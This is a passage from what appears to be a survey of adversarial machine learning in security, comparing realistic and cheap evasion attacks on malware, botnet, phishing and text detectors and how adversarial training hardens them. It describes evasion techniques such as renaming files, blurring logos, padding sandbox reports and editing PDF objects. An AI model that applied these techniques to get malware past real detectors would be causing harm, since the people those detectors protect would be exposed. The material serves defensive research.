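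An altered vector that obeys every stated rule may still not correspond to an attack that someone can carry out. Dyrmishi and colleagues note that all rule-obeying examples are possible in reality only when the rules capture every constraint in the domain. People write those rules or infer them from data, and either way they may miss some. In the Android example, a rule that every map needs location permission would have exposed the faulty plan, but nobody can write down every side effect for every app. Even a complete set of rules for valid traffic would not show whether a particular bot could produce that traffic and still do its work.

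What counts as a realistic attack depends on the domain. In their experiments, Dyrmishi and colleagues count an attack on botnet traffic as realistic if it obeys the domain's rules. For malware, they count an attack as realistic only if it alters actual files, so one that changes only the features is unrealistic even if it obeys the rules.

Realistic attacks also take more computing time and engineering work. Against the malware detector, PGD needed 0.002 seconds per example, the rule-obeying attack 36 seconds and the attack on real files 45.3 seconds, which is 22,650 times as long as PGD. For text, the realistic attacks took only about four to five times as long as the unrealistic one. Standard software libraries include PGD, but a domain expert usually has to write the rules for a realistic attack, and anyone altering live malware has to work in an isolated environment. This is why Dyrmishi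 and colleagues went on to test whether training on unrealistic examples, which are faster and easier to generate, would be enough.

### What the attacker knows

Two attackers who can make the same changes may differ in how well they choose among them. Pierazzi and colleagues describe an attacker's knowledge in terms of the training data, the features, the learning algorithm and the model's parameters. An attacker who knows all four can compute gradients. At the other extreme, an attacker may know only roughly what kind of features the detector uses.

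How much an attacker can learn also depends on the detector's output. Suppose an attacker makes one edit and the reported probability of "malicious" falls from 0.93 to 0.88. The edit evidently helped, so the attacker can keep it and try another. If the detector reports only labels, it returns "malicious" both times, and the attacker can't tell whether the edit helped.

Attackers can make up for some of this by practising on a surrogate, a classifier of their own trained for the same task. The attack in *REPLICANT* uses reinforcement learning on a surrogate to work out which changes to make and when to submit the result to the real detector. It receives only labels from the real detector, and the surrogate is trained on different data. Its average success rate was 78.8% across seven Android detectors and three feature sets. Hiding the scores makes evasion harder, but this result suggests it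 is a weak defence on its own.

It can be hard to tell from a paper what its attacker knows. Researchers usually call an attacker with full access "white-box" and one with little or no access "black-box". Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022), in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, reviewed 88 papers on attacks and defences and found that these words had no fixed meaning. An attacker who knew the model but not its training data was "gray-box" in one paper and "white-box" in another. They recommend describing the attacker's knowledge as perfect, limited or zero, and stating which part of the system that knowledge covers and what output the attacker sees.

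*REPLICANT* separates an attack's capability set, the changes it is permitted to make, from its strategy for choosing among them. If a new attack has both a better strategy and a larger capability set, its higher success rate doesn't show which of the two was responsible. All the attacks in the study therefore used the same capability set.

### Queries, time and money

Few deployed systems let an attacker send thousands of altered files to a classifier and read its answers, though attackers are usually pictured doing this. Apruzzese and colleagues describe how Facebook fights spam in four layers. The first checks for automated activity and blocks rapid, repeated queries. The second checks for fake or stolen accounts, the third for unusual behaviour, and only the fourth examines the content. Someone whose post disappears generally can't tell which layer caught it, and the same post may get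 a different response another time.

Apruzzese and colleagues also looked for adversarial examples in the logs of a commercial phishing detector that examines screenshots of web pages. In July 2022, the detector flagged 9,174 pages as uncertain and passed them to human analysts. The researchers went through about 4,600 of these until they found 100 that might be adversarial examples. The attackers had used simple tricks, such as altering the style of the company's name (25 pages), blurring the logo (23) or cropping it (20), and the researchers found no sign that they had computed gradients.

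This is suggestive, but the researchers examined only pages about which the detector was uncertain, so they would have missed the most successful attacks, which make the detector confidently wrong. They also acknowledge that they couldn't prove how any particular page was made.

The number of queries is a poor measure of the effort an attack takes, even when the attacker can query the detector freely. Apruzzese and colleagues analysed a 2021 competition in which contestants altered ten phishing pages to evade seven detectors. Four teams evaded every detector with every page, using 320, 343, 608 and 9,982 queries. The winning team used the fewest queries, but its two members relied on detailed knowledge of web pages and finished on day 42. The third-placed entrant worked alone and finished on day 12. The fourth team had probably automated its queries, which would have taken little human effort.

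They advise judging how probable an attack is by weighing the attacker's likely gain against the cost of the attack, including people's time. The defender can then combine this probability with the potential damage to decide whether a countermeasure is worth its price. Of the 88 papers, 27% did not mention economics. *You Don’t Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) uses a model of such costs to argue that adversarial attacks are improbable in most business settings.

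Attacks that take little effort can still do some damage. *SpacePhish* (Apruzzese, Conti and Yuan, 2022) tested phishing detectors against 12 evasion attacks. The realistic attacks reduced performance by 3–10%, though some detectors withstood the most realistic ones.

*A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) argues against resource-intensive defences for network intrusion detectors. It says that real attackers can't see a deployed model's gradients or query it from outside, and that there is no concrete evidence that any of them has used gradients to evade such a detector. The first point is hard to dispute for most systems. But an attacker can search without gradients. The attack in *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* used gradients to pick promising changes, and the paper suggests that a real attacker could instead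 try random changes and keep the best. It assumes this substitution would work and doesn't test it. If that assumption is right, the absence of gradients in real attacks is weak evidence about which evasions attackers can find.

### Why train against an attacker with full access

A defender can assume that the attacker knows everything about the model without assuming that the attacker can change everything about a program. Let $\mathcal{S}$ be the set of realistic changes and $\delta_A$ the change that some particular attacker chooses from it. Whatever the attacker knows,

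$$L(\theta, x+\delta_A, y)\ \le\ \max_{\delta\in\mathcal{S}} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)$$

The right-hand side is the worst-case loss from the min-max objective. An attacker with limited knowledge of the model can't choose a more damaging change from $\mathcal{S}$ than the worst one, so a classifier that withstands the worst change also withstands that attacker. Better access to the model also helps the training attack get closer to the worst-case loss.

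*REPLICANT* gives two practical reasons for assuming that the attacker has full knowledge of the model. Defenders have complete access to their own model, so they may as well use the strongest realistic attack. And if a test restricts what the attacker knows, a low success rate may mean only that the attacker searched badly. Pierazzi and colleagues add Kerckhoffs' principle, a rule from cryptography that a system should stay secure even if its design becomes known.

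Despite their doubts about gradients, Apruzzese and colleagues consider it appropriate for researchers to assume attackers with perfect knowledge. They also see value in defences against attackers who know less, because such attackers are likely in practice. They accept that a company may reasonably deal with more common threats first, since security evaluations are costly.

### When the capability set is wrong

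The inequality holds only if the attacker's change belongs to $\mathcal{S}$. Suppose that in the two-feature example, the real attacker can shift the shortcut by 3, but the defender believes that the attacker can shift the core feature by 3 and does not change the shortcut. Training against this imagined attacker makes the core feature useless, because a shift of 3 outweighs its average of 1. The detector then relies entirely on the shortcut.

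| Detector | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, core feature shifted | Robust accuracy, shortcut shifted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 98.7% | 81.4% | 32.7% |
| Trained against the imagined attacker | 97.7% | 97.7% | 15.9% |
| Trained against the real attacker | 84.1% | 2.3% | 84.1% |

Against the real attacker, the detector is about half as accurate as one with no adversarial training. The defender would test it against the imagined attack, find a robust accuracy of 97.7% and conclude that the training had worked.

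Making the set larger than necessary can also weaken the detector. If the defender assumes that the attacker can shift both features by 3, neither feature is useful, and the detector can do no better than guess. Every change that the defender adds to the set without good reason may keep the detector from using a feature that would have helped.

Errors of this kind are easy to make with malware. Many capability sets let the attacker add features but not remove them, because removal could break the program or would require its source code. That restriction is reasonable for a criminal who modifies someone else's finished malware, but the original author has the source code. Park and Yener observe that an attacker with the source code can easily make certain changes when compiling the program. In *REPLICANT*, the robustness that detectors had gained from adversarial training shrank as the attacker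 became able to make changes outside the defender's set.

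## Whether cheap, unrealistic attacks can harden a classifier

A defender may need thousands of attacked examples for training, so PGD's speed is attractive even though most of its outputs match no real object. Pierazzi and colleagues showed that a detector is safe from every real attack if it withstands every permitted change to the feature vector, even if many of those changes are impossible in practice. This gives some reason to hope that a defender could train against an overly broad set of changes and still gain protection from realistic attacks.

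A set that is too large may keep the detector from using features it needs, as happened in the two-feature example when the defender assumed the attacker could shift both. PGD also finds only some of the damaging changes in the set, and a realistic attack may find others.

### The same test in three domains

Dyrmishi and colleagues trained each classifier in three ways: on clean data only, with an unrealistic attack that takes little compute, and with a realistic attack. Both attacks supplied the same number of examples. The researchers then tested all three versions against a realistic attack, using three text datasets, three botnet traffic datasets and one dataset of Windows programs.

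The text classifiers were for film reviews (Rotten Tomatoes), offensive tweets and news topics (AG News). The realistic attack, TextFooler, replaces influential words with synonyms, so that "poorly executed comedy" becomes "faintly executed comedy". The unrealistic one, DeepWordBug, changes single characters and might turn "poorly" into "pKorly". A proofreading program filtered out 87.4% of the successful DeepWordBug examples but only 7.3% of TextFooler's. Dyrmishi and colleagues also tested with PWWS, a second synonym attack they had not used in training.

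For botnet traffic, the realistic attack was FENCE, which changes the feature with the largest gradient and then adjusts every feature that depends on it to keep the values consistent. The unrealistic attack was PGD, which takes less compute, but none of its examples satisfied the constraints of network traffic.

For Windows malware, the realistic attack was AIMED, which makes ten changes to the actual file. It runs the variants in a sandbox to check that they still work and uses a genetic algorithm to develop the promising ones. The detector was a random forest that used 24,222 static features. Besides PGD, Dyrmishi and colleagues tried MoEvA2, a genetic search over feature vectors, with and without enforcing rules about Windows files.

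The table gives robust accuracy. The unrealistic attack is DeepWordBug for text and PGD for the rest.

| Data | Attack in the test | Ordinary training | Unrealistic attack in training | Realistic attack in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotten Tomatoes | TextFooler | 5.49% | 9.34% | 17.72% |
| Rotten Tomatoes | PWWS | 12.22% | 19.57% | 27.51% |
| Offensive tweets | TextFooler | 11.56% | 19.20% | 43.21% |
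| Offensive tweets | PWWS | 18.45% | 28.01% | 44.95% |
| AG News | TextFooler | 16.07% | 17.29% | 26.14% |
| AG News | PWWS | 32.37% | 39.87% | 45.72% |
| Botnet, Neris | FENCE | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Botnet, Rbot | FENCE | 84.85% | 100% | 100% |
| Botnet, Virut | FENCE | 70.84% | 100% | 100% |
| Windows programs | AIMED | 76.25% | 76.83% | 95.24% |

Training text classifiers on DeepWordBug's misspellings helped a little, and training on TextFooler's more realistic synonym swaps helped more, but even the best of these classifiers got fewer than half of the altered texts right. Part of the gap between the two kinds of training comes from the choice of test. Against TextFooler, which the synonym-trained classifiers had already seen, training on DeepWordBug gave only 12–31% of the improvement that training on TextFooler did. Against PWWS, which was new to both, it gave 36–56%. The synonym-trained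 classifiers still did better on every dataset, although PWWS favours them because it also swaps synonyms.

Training with PGD looks completely successful on the botnet task, and the result is striking on Neris, the only one of the three botnets where the ordinary detector failed completely. (The paper's text gives slightly different values, such as 96% and 95.3%, where its results table shows 100%.) PGD also reduced performance on ordinary traffic less than FENCE did. Dyrmishi and colleagues measured performance by the area under the ROC curve (AUC), the probability that the detector gives a random botnet flow a higher score than a random normal one. On Virut, the AUC was 80.0% after ordinary training, 78.8% with PGD and 71.9% with FENCE.

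However, the Rbot detector had an AUC of just 63.5% before any hardening, and guessing would give 50%. A detector can also withstand every attack on botnet flows by labelling more traffic as botnet. The AUC might not show this, because it does not depend on the threshold at which the detector raises an alarm. The false-alarm rates before and after hardening would have shown whether this happened.

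On malware, training with the unrealistic PGD attack barely helped, with an improvement of about six files out of roughly 1,070. Both versions of MoEvA2 left the detector slightly worse, at 75.75% with the rules and 75.35% without. In contrast, training on AIMED's files reduced the attack success rate from 23.75% to 4.76% and raised clean accuracy from 90.6% to 91.2%.

### Spending more on the cheap attack

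Because unrealistic examples are quick to produce, a defender could train on more of them. Dyrmishi and colleagues tried this for text by training for 20 epochs instead of 5, with new DeepWordBug examples each epoch. Robust accuracy fluctuated but never reached the level achieved with five epochs of TextFooler. For malware, they raised the number of unrealistic examples from 1,500 to 6,000, and robust accuracy stayed flat.

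They conclude that if unrealistic examples don't help on a small scale, they never will, "regardless of the allocated computational budget". That claim goes further than the experiment, which did not compare the attacks with equal computing time. At the speeds they measured, 1,500 AIMED examples take about 19 hours and 1,500 PGD examples take 3 seconds. Four times as many PGD examples take 12 seconds, while 19 hours is enough time to generate about 34 million. The flat curve still makes it unlikely that more PGD examples would help.

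The results for MoEvA2 are more discouraging. Its examples obey the stated rules, but generating 1,500 of them at 36 seconds each takes 15 hours, nearly as long as with AIMED, and they gave the malware detector no protection.

### Direction, size and choice of features

To explain why the cheap attack worked in one domain and failed in another, Dyrmishi and colleagues compared the changes that the attacks made to the same inputs. Their first measure is cosine similarity, which compares the directions of two changes $\delta_1$ and $\delta_2$:

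$$\cos(\delta_1,\delta_2)=\frac{\delta_1\cdot\delta_2}{\lVert\delta_1\rVert\,\lVert\delta_2\rVert}$$

The first measure is 1 if both changes point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. The second, which they call aggressiveness, is the size of a change divided by the distance from the original input to the nearest real example of the class the attacker is targeting. A value of 0.5 means the attack moved the input half that distance. They calculated both measures from the feature vectors for botnets and malware, and from the last internal layer of the network for text.

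| Data | Cosine similarity | Relative size, unrealistic attack | Relative size, realistic attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotten Tomatoes | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.84 |
| Offensive tweets | 0.92 | 0.78 | 0.80 |
| Botnet, Neris | 0.88 | 0.12 | 0.49 |
| Botnet, Rbot | 0.97 | 0.06 | 0.09 |
| Botnet, Virut | 0.90 | 0.13 | 0.54 |
| Windows programs, PGD | 0.39 | 0.02 | 42.26 |

PGD and FENCE pushed botnet traffic in nearly the same direction, with a cosine of 0.88 (an angle of about 28 degrees), while PGD and AIMED pushed malware in very different directions, with a cosine of 0.39 (about 67 degrees).

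The features each attack changed fit this pattern. In the botnet experiment, PGD changed every feature it was allowed to, most of them slightly, but by far its largest change was to the number of bytes sent from port 443. FENCE changed only a few features, and its largest change was to the same one. In the malware experiment, PGD again changed nearly every feature, while MoEvA2 changed only features that count how often each byte value occurs. AIMED changed those too, but it also changed many features describing which system functions a program imports. A detector trained on PGD or MoEvA2 examples therefore had little chance to learn about the region of feature space that AIMED used.

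This explains the malware failure convincingly, but it does not account for all the results. The cosines for text are as high as those for botnets, and the sizes match better, yet the protection for text was only partial. Dyrmishi and colleagues attribute the partial protection to the TextFooler examples covering more of the network's internal space than the DeepWordBug examples, which cluster together. However, they measure spread by summing distances from the centre of each group, so an attack with more successful examples can get a higher value even if its examples are no more spread out.

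The sizes are also less similar for botnets than Dyrmishi and colleagues suggest, since FENCE's changes on Neris and Virut were about four times as large as PGD's. For malware, they report an average size of 0.02 with a standard deviation of 629 for MoEvA2, and an average of 42 with a standard deviation of 0 for AIMED. Sizes are never negative, so a few thousand of them that average 0.02 cannot vary that much, and the two standard deviations were probably swapped. If so, a few very large changes account for most of AIMED's average, and its typical change may be much smaller.

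Direction, size and choice of features vary together across only a handful of datasets. Nobody in this study changed just one of them, retrained the classifier and checked whether its robustness changed. Dyrmishi and colleagues propose something close to this as future work, which is to steer an attack that needs little compute towards the direction and size of known realistic examples.

### Other explanations for the malware result

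PGD needs gradients, which a random forest doesn't have, so Dyrmishi and colleagues ran PGD on a neural network trained on the same files and used the resulting examples to retrain the forest. The forest may have already labeled some of these examples correctly, and retraining on such examples changes it little. This can't be the whole explanation, because MoEvA2 works without gradients and did no better.

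The malware detector also had only a single round of retraining, which may have left it with new weaknesses, while the botnet detector faced new attacks throughout training. AIMED's examples helped even with a single round, so this difference matters more for comparing domains than for comparing attacks.

The most serious problem is that Dyrmishi and colleagues tested the AIMED-trained detector only against AIMED, which changed the same 266 features in every example. The retrained forest may have learned to recognise those changes, a shortcut like the one Aghakhani and colleagues found with packers. If so, its robust accuracy of 95.24% would be little evidence that it can withstand a different realistic attack. PWWS provided at least a partial check against this for text, but the botnet and malware experiments each had only one realistic attack.

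The study therefore shows that training on unrealistic examples can completely fail to harden a classifier. It gives much weaker evidence that realistic examples provide general protection, and it leaves open whether someone could improve the unrealistic attack enough to make it useful.

### Protecting the features that malware needs

Tong, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Improving Robustness of ML Classifiers against Realizable Evasion Attacks Using Conserved Features*, improved an attack that takes little compute by preventing it from changing some features. They studied four detectors of malicious PDFs. A PDF is a tree of objects such as pages, images and scripts. Two detectors, SL2013 and Hidost, record which paths through this tree are present. The other two are versions of PDFRate, which uses the document's metadata and content, such as its size and how often certain keywords occur. One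 version uses the measured values, and the other records only whether each value is zero.

The realistic attack, EvadeML, inserts, deletes and swaps objects in a real file and uses a sandbox to check that the file is still malicious. The cheap attack starts from the feature vector $x_M$ of a malicious file and looks for a vector $x$ that minimises

$$f(x)+\lambda\sum_i (x_i-x_{M,i})^2$$

where $f(x)$ is the detector's score, with higher values meaning more malicious. The second term is the cost of the changes. If every feature is 0 or 1, each change costs $\lambda$. With $\lambda=0.005$, the attack makes any single change that lowers the score by more than 0.005, and it goes on doing so after the label has flipped. It can therefore make large changes, which PGD did not do in the malware experiment.

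Tong and colleagues attacked the detector, added the altered examples to the training data, retrained it, and repeated these steps. They then ran EvadeML on 100 malicious files kept out of the retraining. The first three results columns in the table show the share of these files that EvadeML failed to disguise.

| Detector | Ordinary training | Retrained with EvadeML | Retrained with the cheap attack | Cheap attack with conserved features |
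|---|---|---|---|---|
| SL2013 | 16% | 96% | 62% | 87% |
| Hidost | 2% | 98% | 70% | 100% |
| PDFRate, measured values | 2% | 96% | 100% | not applicable |
| PDFRate, zero or non-zero | 100% | not needed | 100% | 100% |

Even the basic unrealistic attack worked much better on PDF malware than on Windows malware. Training against it gave SL2013 more than half of the improvement that training against EvadeML did, and gave Hidost about 70%. For the version of PDFRate that used measured values, it worked slightly better than EvadeML. The other version of PDFRate used the same 135 features in less detail and needed no hardening against EvadeML, so the choice of representation made as much difference as any training method.

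The last column shows the improved cheap attack. Tong and colleagues define a conserved feature as one that an attacker can't change on its own without breaking the malicious behaviour, such as the path to the embedded script that does the damage. Their automated procedure found 8 such features among the 6,087 in SL2013, 7 among the 961 in Hidost and 4 among the 135 in PDFRate. They then required the cheap attack to keep $x_i=x_{M,i}$ for every conserved feature $i$. It can still change every other feature, including in ways that no real file could match.

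The condition probably helps because the plain attack can delete the script, which a real attacker can't do without making the file harmless. The altered file looks like a harmless document but is labeled malicious in the training data. The detector then learns to give less weight to its most reliable evidence and to flag harmless documents. The results on ordinary files fit this explanation. Retraining with the plain attack clearly reduced the share of malware that SL2013 caught at very low false-alarm rates, and most of this loss disappeared once the conserved features were held fixed.

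Statistics alone are not enough to find conserved features. When Tong and colleagues used a standard selection method to reduce SL2013 to its eight most predictive features, only three were conserved. Features that predict malware well often reflect a malware writer's laziness, such as leaving out the document's author name, and are easy to change. Expert judgement gave mixed results. Fixing only the JavaScript-related features, as an expert might, gave 100% for SL2013 but 53% for Hidost.

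A detector that uses only the conserved features is no substitute for retraining. The version of SL2013 limited to those features withstood EvadeML completely, but it missed 11% of ordinary malware at a false-alarm rate of 4%.

### When the realistic attack is the wrong one

Tong and colleagues also tested the hardened detectors against five attacks not used in training, a test that was missing for AIMED. One of these attacks, MalGAN, trains a neural network to add features typical of harmless files. Against it, most of the detectors that had learned to resist EvadeML had a robust accuracy of 0%, while those retrained with the unrealistic attack and conserved features all scored 100%.

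Another attack hid the conserved features themselves by exploiting a flaw in how the researchers' copy of PDFRate reads keywords. A detector that used only those features caught nothing. Detection fell to 30% for the EvadeML-trained version with measured values, while the other version, trained on the unrealistic attack with conserved features, still caught 98%. Conserved features had evidently shaped the training, but the detector also relied on other evidence.

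Both kinds of training were less effective against one attack, which inserts a malicious script into a harmless document, sometimes at a path that SL2013 and Hidost don't record. Retraining can't make a detector use information that its features leave out. Even so, Hidost retrained with conserved features did almost 20 percentage points better than a detector based on those features alone.

These results are evidence against the rule that training on more realistic attacks makes a classifier more robust. EvadeML's files were real and working, but they covered only the changes that its search tended to make. The unrealistic attack covered many more, including those that later attacks used. The evidence is limited, because the EvadeML results rest on only 100 files, MalGAN altered feature vectors without producing PDFs, and Tong and colleagues defined conserved features only for binary features.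 It may be harder to define what malware must preserve when the features are continuous, such as byte frequencies.

### Learning the rules from data

Android detectors suit this approach, since most of their features record whether an app has some permission or function. Podschwadt and Takabi (2019), in *Effectiveness of Adversarial Examples and Defenses for Malware Classification*, compared four defences on such features, and adversarial training was the only one that helped substantially. They used a multi-step gradient attack with rounding, and the training objective included only vectors that preserved the malware's function. On a dataset of 398 apps, adversarial training reduced the success rate of that attack from 100% to 7.8%, and of a different attack that only added features from 100% to 27.5%.

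After adversarial training, two attacks that removed features typical of malware still succeeded every time. Podschwadt and Takabi regard removal as much harder for a real attacker, and their training did not cover it. A third attack, which could both remove and add features, succeeded only 25.5% of the time. Extra options can't make an attack weaker if they are used well, so the lower rate reflects a poor search rather than a more robust detector. The test set had only about 50 malicious apps, so each one changed these rates by about two percentage points.

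Fixing the conserved features or forbidding removals still allows combinations that no app could have, like the map without location permission in the earlier Android example. To address this, Bostani, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *Level Up with RealAEs*, learned from data which features depend on one another and applied these dependencies to the altered vectors during adversarial training, without building any apps. This avoids most of the work of a realistic attack and concentrates training on parts of the feature space that real apps can reach.

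Bostani and colleagues report that this defence worked better for Drebin, the Android detector that Pierazzi and colleagues attacked, than training on unrestricted examples. It also outperformed an earlier method that allows larger changes to some features than to others. The learned dependencies also helped to distinguish realistic examples from unrealistic ones, which suggests that at least some of these dependencies hold in real apps.

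This seems to conflict with MoEvA2's failure on Windows malware, where the examples also obeyed the stated rules. But an attack may find only some of the vectors its rules allow. MoEvA2 changed only the byte frequencies, where the rules were easiest to satisfy, and never explored the imported functions. A defender who uses learned rules therefore has to check both that the examples are possible and that they cover all the features a real attacker would change.

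Bostani (2025), in *Rethinking the Security of Machine Learning in Malware Detection*, treats realism as one of several factors that determine whether adversarial training works, along with feature representation and model flexibility. He argues that researchers should study these factors together because studying each in isolation can mislead. For example, changing only the feature representation between the two versions of PDFRate raised robust accuracy from 2% to 100%.

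Researchers can check a feature-space defence by also testing it on real objects. The benchmark in *DeepTrust* (2025) has two tracks for Android detectors, one with altered feature vectors and one with altered apps. A detector that does well only on the feature-vector track may be resisting attacks that nobody could carry out.

### Loans, web addresses and other tables

Some classifiers work on tables of numbers that must obey explicit rules, with no separate file to alter. In a loan application, for example, the instalment has to follow from the amount, the interest rate and the term. An attack on such a classifier can be fully realistic if it obeys a complete set of these rules.

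*A Unified Framework for Adversarial Attack and Defense in Constrained Feature Space* (2021), which introduced MoEvA2, tested adversarial retraining on credit, botnet, malware and web address data. On the botnet data, retraining a neural network on MoEvA2's examples cut MoEvA2's success rate from 100% to 0.8%. On the credit data, it cut the success rate of C-PGD, a version of PGD that takes the rules into account, from 9.85% to 2.70%.

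The credit result is less impressive than it looks, because C-PGD rarely succeeded even before the defence. MoEvA2 still succeeded against one of the retrained credit models 94.9% of the time. Anyone who had tested that model only with C-PGD, the faster attack, would have thought it nearly safe, so fast attacks can mislead a defender in evaluation as well as in training.

These experiments also help explain MoEvA2's failure against AIMED. Training with rule-obeying examples can work very well against an attacker who searches the same space of rule-obeying vectors, but AIMED altered files and reached vectors that MoEvA2's search had missed.

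### Turning altered vectors back into file names

If the problem is that no object matches an altered vector, another solution is to build the object during training. Galovic, Bosansky and Lisy (2021), in *Improving Robustness of Malware Classifiers using Adversarial Strings*, did this for a detector that reads the names of the files a program opens or creates.

They trained an encoder, a neural network that turns each file name into 128 numbers, and a decoder that turns the numbers back into a name. A classifier then labelled each program using the numbers for all its file names. To attack the classifier, they used PGD to change the numbers, decoded the result into new names and encoded those names again. The re-encoding is needed because the decoder is imperfect, and a change to the numbers that fools the classifier may be lost in decoding. The attack counts as successful only if the new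 names fool the classifier.

They compared adversarial training on the altered numbers directly, which is the usual shortcut, with adversarial training on the decoded names. The table shows robust accuracy on attacked names, averaged over seven runs, with attacks made against three different classifiers.

| Classifier used to make the attack | Trained on altered numbers | Trained on decoded names |
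|---|---|---|
| Ordinary classifier | 90.0% | 95.2% |
| Classifier trained on altered numbers | 65.4% | 91.0% |
| Classifier trained on decoded names | 76.8% | 85.1% |

The first hardened classifier got 65.4% right against an attack made specifically for it, and the second got 85.1%. Their clean accuracy was nearly the same, at 91.8% and 91.2%, compared with 93.6% after ordinary training.

Training on altered numbers did not match training on names, even with a stronger attack. When Galovic and colleagues varied the PGD step size, robust accuracy from training on altered numbers reached as high as 97.5%, but clean accuracy then fell to 82.2%. Training on names reached a robust accuracy of 98.3% with a clean accuracy of 88.0%. These were single runs against attacks made for the ordinary classifier, so small differences between them mean little.

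This comparison is cleaner than the one between PGD and AIMED because both training methods use the same gradient attack on the same classifier and differ mainly in whether the altered numbers are turned into names. As with AIMED, though, the test attack generates examples the same way as the more successful training method, which gives that method an advantage. Tsingenopoulos and colleagues also included a gradient-based baseline when they tested their antivirus model.

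The decoded names are also only partly realistic. In one published example, the attack changes the file extension ".ini" to ".eni". Galovic and colleagues did not check whether a program would still work with its new file names. A temporary file can usually have any name, but a program that looks for a specific system file will fail if the name changes by a single letter.

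## Hardening an antivirus model with a reinforcement-learning attacker

AutoRobust, a method developed by Tsingenopoulos and colleagues, hardens the antivirus model using a reinforcement-learning agent as the attacker. When the agent changes a name in a sandbox report, AutoRobust makes the same change throughout the report so that renamed files stay consistent. The team presented the work at RAID, a security conference, in autumn 2024, and the research group S2Lab has made the code public.

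### How the model reads a report

Most classifiers need inputs of a fixed length, but sandbox reports range from about ten words to hundreds of thousands. The vendor's model handles this variation with hierarchical multiple-instance learning (HMIL), which treats a report as a tree. Each branch is a category, such as "files written", and holds a list of entries.

*Explaining Classifiers Trained on Raw Hierarchical Multiple-Instance Data* (Pevný, Lisý and colleagues, 2022) describes how such a model works. The model turns every entry into a short vector, combines the vectors in each list into one, and repeats this up the tree until a single vector represents the whole report. The order of the entries makes no difference. If a category is missing, the model fills in a value learned during training. A few ordinary network layers then turn the final vector into a probability for each label.

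What an attacker can gain by adding entries to a list depends on how the model combines them. Bošanský, Kouba and colleagues (2022), in *Avast-CTU Public CAPE Dataset*, trained a model of the same kind that keeps both the mean and the maximum of each list. Suppose one number in the vectors is 1 for a suspicious file name and 0 for any other, and a report lists ten files, one of them suspicious. The mean is 0.1 and the maximum is 1. If the attacker adds 90 ordinary names, the mean falls to 0.01 but the maximum stays at 1. Padding can therefore mislead a model that relies on the mean. Retraining can teach the model to rely on the maximum, but replacing the suspicious name with an ordinary one lowers both.

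Tsingenopoulos and colleagues trained the vendor's type of model on their own collection of 26,200 programs, so they did not test the product that customers run. The 17,600 malicious programs came from VirusTotal, date from 2017 to 2020 and belong to three families of related malware (virlock, vobfus and shipup). The 8,600 harmless ones came from Chocolatey, a public repository of Windows software, and date from 2012 to 2020. Arp and colleagues warn against mixing sources in this way.

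### The permitted edits

The report summary that the detector reads has 13 categories. An average report contains about 1,000 entries and 70,000 characters.

| Part of the report | Number of categories | Add | Replace | Remove |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Files: all, read, written, deleted | 4 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Registry keys: all, read, written, deleted | 4 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Commands executed | 1 | Yes | Yes | No |
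| System functions looked up | 1 | Yes | No | No |
| Mutexes (named locks that programs use to coordinate) | 1 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Background services: created, started | 2 | Yes | Yes | No |

The assumed attacker has perfect knowledge of the detector and has the malware's source code, but may change that code only in ways that keep the malware working. In an example from Tsingenopoulos and colleagues, a program that runs a Windows utility to alter the firewall settings has to keep calling that utility by its real name, but it can rename its own file. If the agent replaces "malicious.exe" with "hello.exe" in one command, AutoRobust replaces every other mention of the file too.

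These rules allow some edits that a real attacker could hardly make. In the published example of a disguised report, one new file path contains more than 60 nested folders and over 500 characters, while the standard file functions of Windows 7 accept paths of only about 260 characters. Another edit moves what appears to be the program's own file from a temporary folder to the home folder of a user called "horseback", but malware authors don't normally choose the names of their victims' accounts. Edits like these can make the original detector look weaker than it would be against a real attacker, and training against them may make the detector discard evidence it could have kept.

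By contrast, the ban on removals is too strict if the attacker has the source code, because they could delete a telltale file write that the malware doesn't need.

### An attacker that chooses one edit at a time

Tsingenopoulos and colleagues treat evasion as a Markov decision process, a standard model of sequential decisions, because one edit can change how useful the next one is. At each step the agent observes a state, takes an action and receives a reward. The next state depends only on the current state and the action.

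An action in AutoRobust combines three choices:

- What to do: add an entry, replace the next entry in a category, or replace an entry that an explanation method has picked out as important.
- Where to do it: one of the 13 categories.
- How to form a replacement: random characters, an English word, a word found in reports of the class the agent is aiming for, or a mixture.

Added entries always come from reports of the agent's target class, and common entries are more likely to be chosen. There are 3 × 13 × 4 = 156 possible combinations, but AutoRobust blocks those that break the rules. An agent that edited single characters would have had far more options, and the researchers found such an agent too hard to train on reports of this size.

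The state is the vector of 32 numbers that represents the report near the end of the detector's network. The reward is the fall in the detector's score for the correct class plus the rise in its score for the target class. In some runs, the reward also includes a small penalty for each edit or forbidden move. An attempt ends when the detector mislabels the report or the agent reaches its limit of 1,000 or 2,000 edits. The agent then moves on to another report.

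Because the agent edits the report directly, it avoids the inverse feature-mapping problem.

### Finding the entries that decide the verdict

With about 1,000 entries to choose from, an agent could waste most of its edits on entries that don't affect the detector's score. The explanation method, from Pevný and colleagues, searches for the smallest part of a report that still gets the same label. It ranks the branches of the tree by their influence on the score, adds them in that order until the detector's confidence is high enough, and then tries removing each one. Working down the tree one level at a time saves a lot of computation, because removing an unnecessary branch also removes everything below it.

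Pevný and colleagues tried the method on a malware detector trained on full sandbox reports, which averaged about 99,000 items. The explanations usually consisted of a single item, and for some programs that item was the date and time of the sandbox run. The researchers had collected the malicious and harmless programs in different periods, and the detector had learned to distinguish the periods. They standardised all the time fields and retrained the detector.

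The method is better suited to replacing entries than to adding them. As Pevný and colleagues acknowledge, it can't find entries that would change the label if added. It also returns only one sufficient set of entries. If either of two file names is enough to identify a program as malware, the method may return only one of them. Replacing that name won't change the label, so the agent will need another explanation. If the explanation consists of a system function, the agent can't replace it.

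### Fifteen rounds of attack and retraining

Each round begins with new agents that have no information about the detector. They attack reports that the detector labels correctly, and AutoRobust adds the altered reports to a growing adversarial dataset. The detector then trains for one epoch on a mixture of original and altered reports, all with their correct labels. Tsingenopoulos and colleagues repeated this 15 times.

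They started with new agents because agents from earlier rounds often failed against the retrained detector. If they had kept the old agents, the falling success rate would have looked like robustness, even though the detector had mostly learned to resist those agents' particular tactics. For the same reason, the final test used an agent trained from scratch and reports that neither the agent nor the detector had seen.

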